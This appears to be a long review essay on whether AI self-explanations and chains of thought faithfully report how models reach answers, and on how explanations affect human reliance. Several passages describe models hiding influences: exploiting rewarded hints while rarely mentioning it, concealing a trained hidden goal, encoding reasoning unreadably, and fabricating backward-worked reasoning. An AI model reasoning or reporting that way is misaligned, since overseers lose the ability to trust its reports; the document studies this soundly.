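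### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Hint experiments look for causes that are missing from the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether the text that is there makes any difference to the answer. They had a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) answer questions from eight sets, usually with three to six sentences of reasoning, and then changed the reasoning in four ways:

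- **Cutting:** they stopped the reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left.
- **Adding a mistake:** they changed one sentence so that it was wrong, and let the model continue from there.
- **Filler:** they replaced the whole text with rows of dots.
- **Rewording:** another model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question.

One question describes a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In this case, the answer depended on the written reasoning.

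On other questions the text hardly mattered. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and show, roughly, how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or added a mistake:

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
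| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer no matter how little of the reasoning it had. On the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

The rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that extra tokens help simply by giving the model room for unwritten computation. Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, so the wording probably did not contain a hidden code. Both results are for a single model from 2023.

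A low score does not show that the reasoning is false. A mechanic may recognise a clogged filter at once and then accurately explain how he recognised it, even though the explanation comes too late to affect the diagnosis. Lanham and colleagues make the same point, and add that they had no independent way to find out how the model had really reasoned.

### Adding one way and describing another

In 2025 researchers gained a partial view of that hidden reasoning by tracing the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that researchers can connect with a meaning. For the sum 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

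- One path estimates the size of the result. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, much as a child uses a memorised table, and gets a result ending in 5.

The two paths together give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths and no carrying.

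The model's explanation is a good justification, since anyone can use the schoolbook method to check that the answer is 95, but it is wrong as a report of how the model got that answer. Tests that compare only inputs and outputs would probably miss the error, because both methods give the same sums. The two methods can even produce the same mistake. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so would a rough estimate of 88 instead of 92, because 85 is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 88.

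The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its arithmetic to get sums right by any method that worked. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by turning it, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward three hours adds three to the time. Schools don't teach addition that way, so a model that imitates people's explanations is unlikely to describe it.

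This example concerns an explanation requested after a one-word answer. If the model had written the sum out in columns first, it might have used those columns to get the answer. The researchers also traced some written reasoning and found that it matched the model's computation in some cases but not in others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model did take the root of 64, as it wrote. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not compute, and the prompt included somebody else's final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed the cosine to fit.

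REX also started from the conclusion and looked for a path to it, but only after the expert system had finished. In these examples, the language model's backward search is hidden in text that appears to be working towards an answer. The researchers picked the problems by hand, and their method often fails to give a clear account of what a model did, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

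Fazl Barez and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The evidence above supports that general conclusion if an explanation has to identify what produced the answer. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether 0.8 came from a calculation or from the number 4, or whether a professor's opinion decided a question that is discussed on its merits in the reasoning. But a text that fails as an explanation can still be evidence, just as a patient's description of her pain is useful to doctors even though it is often wrong about the cause.

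### Explanations that help an observer predict the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how good that evidence is by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. They object that most other tests look for failures, either by tricking a model with hints or by catching errors in its reasoning. Such tricks should work less often as models improve, leaving tests that depend on them with less to measure. Hints still worked on the models in *Lie to Me*, whose answers moved to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

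Their measure divides simulatability, the gain in the observer's accuracy, by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the score is 30%. A score of 100% would mean the explanation allows perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean it makes predictions worse.

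They applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, employee resignations, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second patient, who differed in at most two respects. The second patient also came from the data, which avoided the medically impossible patients that researchers can create by changing facts at will.

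On average, every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% when normalised. At best, the explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations given to users.

Substantial errors remain, partly because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which no explanation could predict. But for one model, Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored 78%, while its explanations achieved 36%. The average gain also combines very different results across subjects, including 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas.

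The smallest model's explanations misled all five observers in about 15% of cases, and the leading models' explanations did so in 6% to 9%. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question. Across the income data, changing a person's education made misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex or race did not. The models mostly seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the facts that mattered, even though the dilemma looks like a case of a model hiding a preference.

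An explanation can help an observer even if its writer knows nothing about the model's reasoning, as the causal account of dirty filters did for the garage's program. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

| Family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
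| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged knowledge of itself. In this comparison, the models pass the kind of test that Nisbett and Wilson required before crediting a person with self-knowledge.

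But they pass it narrowly, because an outsider's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family. Most of what the observers learned therefore required only a sense of why a language model might reach that answer, not access to the model's workings. An owner who wants to know what the chatbot would conclude about a newer car can reasonably use its explanation, but would do nearly as well with another chatbot's.

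The measure is also a weak test of whether an explanation describes the steps the model took. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would help an observer predict the answer to 36 + 58, even though the model does not add that way. The positive results are therefore compatible with the circuit analysis. A self-explanation can be a fair guide to which facts matter to a model even if it describes poorly how the model combines them.

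### When the model cannot do without the text

Another defence of chains of thought is that hint experiments test them where they matter least. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning, but it may be unable to solve a long problem unless it writes down intermediate results and uses them later. *Lie to Me* reports a related point from Bowen Baker and colleagues, that reasoning text can be highly informative about behaviour that matters for safety without mirroring the model's computation perfectly.

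Lanham and colleagues found some early support for this. Reasoning changed the answer most often on algebra problems, which the model did badly on without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, reasoning mattered more when the problem was harder and the model smaller. They suggested using a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important, since it will depend more on what it writes.

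The argument is a good one, but it covers only the steps that the model cannot do without writing them out. If the owner's chatbot has to write out a long calculation to estimate how much dirt her filter has collected, the arithmetic will appear in the text. But its initial assumption about how dusty her roads are could still come from a mechanic's stray remark, which the text might not mention. On the algebra problems, too, more than half of the cuts left the answer unchanged.

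Even if a model needs the text to reach its answer, people may not be able to read the reasoning in it. *Lie to Me* cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text in ways that a human reader would not notice. The paraphrasing test found no sign of this in 2023, but it would have to be repeated for each new model.

More capable models also need to write out less reasoning for any given task. If the pattern in Lanham and colleagues' results continues, models will need written reasoning only for increasingly hard tasks. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, the extent to which people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

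### What a model can put into words

If a model explains itself imperfectly, the reason may be that it can describe only some of its internal activity. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues examined this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in language models and took no position on whether models have experiences.

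A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. The researchers wanted to find the patterns in this state that dispose the model to use a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final state) ÷ ∂(state at that layer)

over a thousand texts and many positions in them. This measures how a small change at one layer usually affects the final state, from which the model chooses its words. Averaging is important because it removes effects that are peculiar to one text. The result gives one pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers call combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

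In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then tested whether this effect depended on the J-space. They split the model's full internal representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

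A model can also use information without making it available for report. The researchers gave the model a passage about past events and asked it to continue. It used the past tense correctly, but "past" never appeared among the strongest patterns in the J-space. When they asked when the events took place before giving it the same passage, the word did appear as the model processed the text, so the question had changed what the model represented in a form it could report.

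When a user asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the relevant information may never have been in a form the model could report, but telling the model in advance that it will be asked may change how it processes the case. People have a similar problem, because they can report only what passed through their short-term memory.

According to Anthropic's summary of the work, most of what a model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. Models that could not use it still conversed normally but lost more demanding abilities. This fits the argument about necessary text, since deliberate reasoning seems to use the same reportable patterns, while routine processing does not. If the two paths to 95 lie outside the J-space, this might also explain the addition example, but that would need testing.

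The experiments show that a model can report which concept is active, such as a sport. To explain a decision, it would also have to report which of its active concepts led to that decision, and it can name "rugby" without doing so. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as an approximation.

### Training models to give better reports

Rewarding a model for correct answers does little to make its explanations more faithful. In Anthropic's 2025 hint study, such training made reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Models trained in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

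Mayne and colleagues are more hopeful about training models to report on themselves accurately. They cite several recent projects that fine-tuned models to describe internal information more accurately, including one that trains models to produce "confessions". They also applied their measure to successive versions of one model, Olmo 3, and found signs that faithfulness rises during the later stages of ordinary training. They suggest using the measure as a training reward.

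That would reward a model for describing its decisions better, but also for making decisions that are easier to describe. If GPT-5.2 had followed its principle about not taking active measures, the explanation it gave would have been true. Changing the decisions is legitimate, and Clancey and Swartout did much the same when they rebuilt their programs around knowledge that the programs could explain. But it might make a model less accurate if the best way to predict heart disease is too complicated to put in a paragraph.

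Gurnee and colleagues showed that training a model on reports can change its behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they had not trained it on. Words such as "honest" became active in the J-space in those conversations, and when the researchers removed these patterns, most of the improvement disappeared.

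Training can also make a model's reports about itself less faithful. In a separate project, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and penalised it for mentioning that goal, and it then failed to disclose the goal when asked. When training improves a model's reports on a test, researchers therefore need to check its reports in situations the training did not cover, particularly since models can learn to satisfy one measure of faithfulness without satisfying the others.

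### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement would go away if both sides said which claim they were testing. Mayne and colleagues show that explanations carry information about which inputs matter. This is consistent with the circuit analysis, which shows that an explanation can be wrong about the steps of the computation.

*Thought Branches* (2025) sets out several ways an unmentioned influence, such as a hint, might get into an answer. The hint might produce reasoning so illogical that the same model would reject it if it had not seen the hint. It might instead slightly bias many sentences, or affect only the start of the reasoning, where the model frames the question, or the end, where it weighs the evidence. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers stop the reasoning at different points, have the model continue many times from each, and see how the distribution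 of final answers shifts. The difference matters in practice because a careful reader can catch bad logic but can't detect a slight bias spread over many plausible sentences by reading a single transcript.

Researchers can best test whether models know their own reasons by choosing those reasons themselves. They could train many copies of one model to diagnose car faults, each by a different rule that no training text states. One copy might rely on the car's age and another on its mileage. Each copy would then explain its diagnoses, and a copy without this training would explain the same diagnoses for comparison. Some rules should be odd, such as blaming the filter more often in red cars, because the comparison copy could guess a sensible rule but would have no reason to guess that colour matters. Mayne and colleagues note that their results come from settings where models have no clear incentive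 to misreport, so researchers should also reward some copies for hiding their rule.

If the copies mention the colour and the outsider does not, self-explanations give observers information they cannot get elsewhere. If the copies write about dirt in the filter, as the outsider would, their explanations deserve about as much trust as a guess by somebody who knows cars.

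## What a convincing story does to the person who relies on it

Kühn and Birk argued, in essence, that an explanation that ignores the trace can still be useful, just as a guess by somebody who knows cars can help an owner get hers repaired. The opposing worry is that a convincing story leads people to accept advice they should reject. To settle this, researchers have to look at what people do with the advice, but early expert-systems researchers mostly asked users what they wanted and how convincing they found it.

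### What physicians asked for and what persuaded auditors

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. They rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important), including these:

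| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make a mistake in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |

Physicians rated explanation first of all 15 items, well ahead of perfect accuracy. The two ratings are consistent, since a doctor who expects occasional errors from a program needs a way to spot them. But the physicians did not say whether the explanation had to report the program's own steps, so Davis and Wick could both have cited the result in support of their positions. A false story can also meet Teach and Shortliffe's recommendation that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive".

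Nearly half of the physicians were rating something they had never used, because they had no experience with computers. Only 41% of the Stanford physicians outside the course returned the questionnaire, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system, which offered traces, justifications and explanations of its strategy. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This is evidence that a record of the rules is not enough, at least if the aim is to convince professionals.

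Ye and Johnson expected their result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to check. Greater acceptance is also hardest to interpret in those fields. Suppose a program warns that a company's accounts are unreliable, and a good justification persuades the auditor. The justification has helped if the warning is right and done harm if it is wrong, but a study of acceptance would count both cases as successes.

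Mueller and colleagues write that persuasion should come only from understanding how a system works and what mistakes it can make. They also recommend measuring how well the person and the machine perform together, which requires cases where the researchers know the right answer.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Three experiments from 2019 to 2021 showed why acceptance is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations containing no information produced about as much trust among people using a nutrition app as real ones did. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built explanations that closely matched a biased model's predictions but left out the inputs behind the bias, and these could mislead domain experts into trusting the model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's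 recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Later experiments with language models point the same way. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult yes-or-no questions and either-or questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

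| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Without any help, people agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

The explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6, so they would improve people's overall accuracy with any model that is right more than about 30% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, these figures imply that people's accuracy would rise from 63% to 72%. But someone who copied every answer without reading the explanation would score 90%, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that people became better at judging the answers.

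People rated justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right answers, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a scale of 1 to 7. When the answer was wrong, an explanation also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

The explanations in this experiment resemble REX's in that the conclusion came first. The researchers gave ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asked why it was correct. ChatGPT produced a justification every time, so the fact that an answer had one gave readers no evidence about whether it was right. Kim and colleagues make no assumption about whether such text describes how a model reached its answer. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of plausible text, not whether a faithful report would have helped readers more.

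### Flaws that readers miss

Readers could protect themselves by checking the reasoning, but they are not very good at it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture and a description of somebody's conduct, together with a model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable and its reasoning. Each person saw one case. In some cases the researchers had removed an important step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they trusted the system:

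| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most people did not notice the missing step. Only 39% reported an error, and some of them were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported one where there was none. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced without any tampering.

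Participants' trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. That is a little too strong, because trust fell by about a point when the flaw was easy to see. More worryingly, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that a participant reported an error by nearly 40% compared with neutral wording, but left trust and agreement about the same. A survey of trust would therefore not have revealed that people were checking less carefully.

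A careful reader with the case in front of her can see all of these flaws in the text. The story about the smell of petrol, by contrast, contains no contradiction and no invented fact. It omits the age of the car, but nobody could know that the program used the age without seeing its rules or testing it. The participants also had a question prompting them to look for errors, unlike people who use a chatbot at home. Ordinary readers seem unlikely to notice an unfaithful story by reading it.

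### When the evidence is within reach

People may do better when they can compare an explanation with something else. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Greta Warren, Jingyi Sun and colleagues asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and a level of certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then use the verdict or choose to do more research.

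One group also got reasons for the verdict, a second got reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. The reasons made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict:

| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
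| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not make people rely on wrong advice when evidence is available. They may be right, but the study could easily have missed a small effect. People who saw reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts 4 points more often, about the same as the 4.6-point increase in the experiment with Theta. An 80% chance of detecting an increase that small would have required about 2,300 independent decisions about wrong verdicts in each group, but each group made fewer than 300.

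Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence, though those given reasons were less likely to open all of it. In the group without reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with reasons. Skipping documents saves effort, but it is risky if the explanation summarises the evidence incorrectly. Several participants found mistakes by comparing the explanations with the evidence, including one who wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

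People also rated the restatement surprisingly useful, at 4.70 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 5.12 for the reasons behind the verdict and 4.98 for the reasons behind the uncertainty. As with Eiband's empty explanations, they credited it with information it did not contain.

The location of the evidence probably matters. In the experiment with Theta, where sources were links to other pages, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Without an explanation, the links still reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%.

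### What different readers lose

Southwick judged an explanation by whether it enables the user to refute the conclusion or to act on it and take responsibility for doing so. What that requires depends on the reader. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* (Kass and Finin, 1988) lists much the same uses for explanations as Southwick does, but also includes showing the user a system's limits, which a persuasive story can hide.

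The story about the smell of petrol, for example, sends a developer looking for a rule that does not exist. She can discover her mistake by deleting the smell from the record and running the program again, so she may lose only an afternoon. She is worse off if the story makes a bad verdict seem reasonable, because then she has no reason to look for the faulty rule, which stays in the program and affects later customers.

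A mechanic who has to act on the verdict faces a different danger. A smell of petrol can mean a leak, which is a fire risk. The story implies that the program took the smell into account and attributed it to the filter, so he may not look for a leak. Kass and Finin note that an explanation should let the user find out whether the system considered all the relevant facts, and this story wrongly suggests that it did.

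The mechanic can also count the same fact twice. Suppose the program uses the coughing and the car's age to put the odds of a clogged filter at 4 to 1, or 80%, but its story does not mention the age. The mechanic knows that old cars are more likely to have clogged filters, so he triples the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. This is too high, because the program had already included the age. The trace would have shown him this, and he would have stayed at 80%. Professionals often combine a program's advice with what they know themselves, and they cannot do this properly without knowing which facts the program used.

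The person with the most to lose may be someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose an insurer uses the garage's program to decide claims, and covers engine repairs but not clogged filters, which it treats as neglect. The neighbour's car is six years old, but a clerk has typed 16, which leads the program to blame the filter. The insurer refuses his claim and encloses the story about the coughing and the smell. He proves that the smell came from a spilled can of petrol, but the refusal stands because the smell played no part in the diagnosis. If the letter had given the car's age as 16, he could have corrected the mistake with one phone call.

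The neighbour's question also differs from the mechanic's. Kass and Finin borrow an idea from philosophers of science, that a "why" question always contrasts what happened with some alternative. In their example, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks and not other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything. Similarly, the mechanic wants to know why the filter is to blame and not the spark plugs. The neighbour wants to know why the insurer refused his claim when it pays others, which an accurate lecture on filters does not explain.

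Even the trace may not give the neighbour everything he needs. Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten, who points out that people can understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions fit with a legal or moral code. The neighbour might accept that the program applied its eight-year limit correctly but object that age is a poor test of neglect. To argue that, he needs to know that the limit exists and why the insurer set it. A rule like the American one on credit notices would not require the insurer to give those reasons.

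### When a sound justification is enough

Kühn and Birk's reply applies best to the mechanic. He can learn what to look for from a textbook account of how dirt blocks a filter, then take the filter out to check. If it is clean, he rejects the verdict. He does not need to know how the program reached it, although the account should not imply that the program used facts it ignored.

The experiment with Theta gives some support for this. By chance, three of the 12 justifications for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the justification contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictory justifications were useful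 because they included something readers could check, whether or not they described any model's reasoning. But the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons, and most people still accepted the wrong answer.

The reply is weaker in a field like auditing, where nobody can check a conclusion by physical inspection, as they could with the filter. There the justification may be the reader's only evidence. A consistent argument for a wrong conclusion would then persuade her without giving her any way to find the error.

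The developer and the neighbour both need to find out what the program did with a particular fact or rule, so a sound justification can't replace a faithful account. A justification helps them only if it happens to mention that fact or rule, as one describing sixteen years of accumulated dirt would.

### Separating faithfulness from plausibility

None of these experiments compared a faithful story with an equally convincing unfaithful one. The auditors saw different kinds of explanation, and Theta's justifications were all produced to specification. The altered reasoning about conduct contained faulty arguments, which may or may not have misdescribed the model. The observers in the prediction study by Mayne and colleagues were language models, not people. Sun distinguishes faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal. An experiment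 would have to vary faithfulness and plausibility independently and measure utility.

A program with known rules would make this possible. Researchers could write four explanations for each verdict:

| | Reads well | Reads badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Coughing points to the fuel supply, and in a car over eight years old that means a clogged filter. | Cough = yes. Rule 1: fuel fault. Age > 8 = yes. Rule 2: filter. |
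| **Unfaithful** | The engine coughs and the car smells of petrol, so the fuel supply is in trouble, and the trouble is a clogged filter. | Cough = yes. Smell = yes. Fuel fault. Filter. |

People who have not seen the rules would first rate how convincing each explanation is, and the researchers would then pair faithful and unfaithful explanations with similar ratings. Any difference in decisions between paired explanations would be due to faithfulness, and any difference between the columns would be due to presentation. A fifth group should get a sound textbook account that makes no claim about the program, and a sixth should get only the verdict.

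The researchers would have to make some of the verdicts wrong by planting problems such as a mistyped age, a bad rule or a recently replaced filter that the program ignores. Developers would look for the faulty rule, mechanics would decide whether to replace the filter, and customers would say which fact in their record they wanted to correct. To detect effects as small as the 4.6 points in the experiment with Theta, the researchers would need roughly 1,200 independent decisions in each group.

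If mechanics rejected as many wrong verdicts with the textbook account as with the faithful story, Kühn and Birk would be right about people who can check the result themselves. Customers could still reject fewer wrong verdicts with the textbook account, because someone whose age is wrong in the record needs to learn that the program used it.
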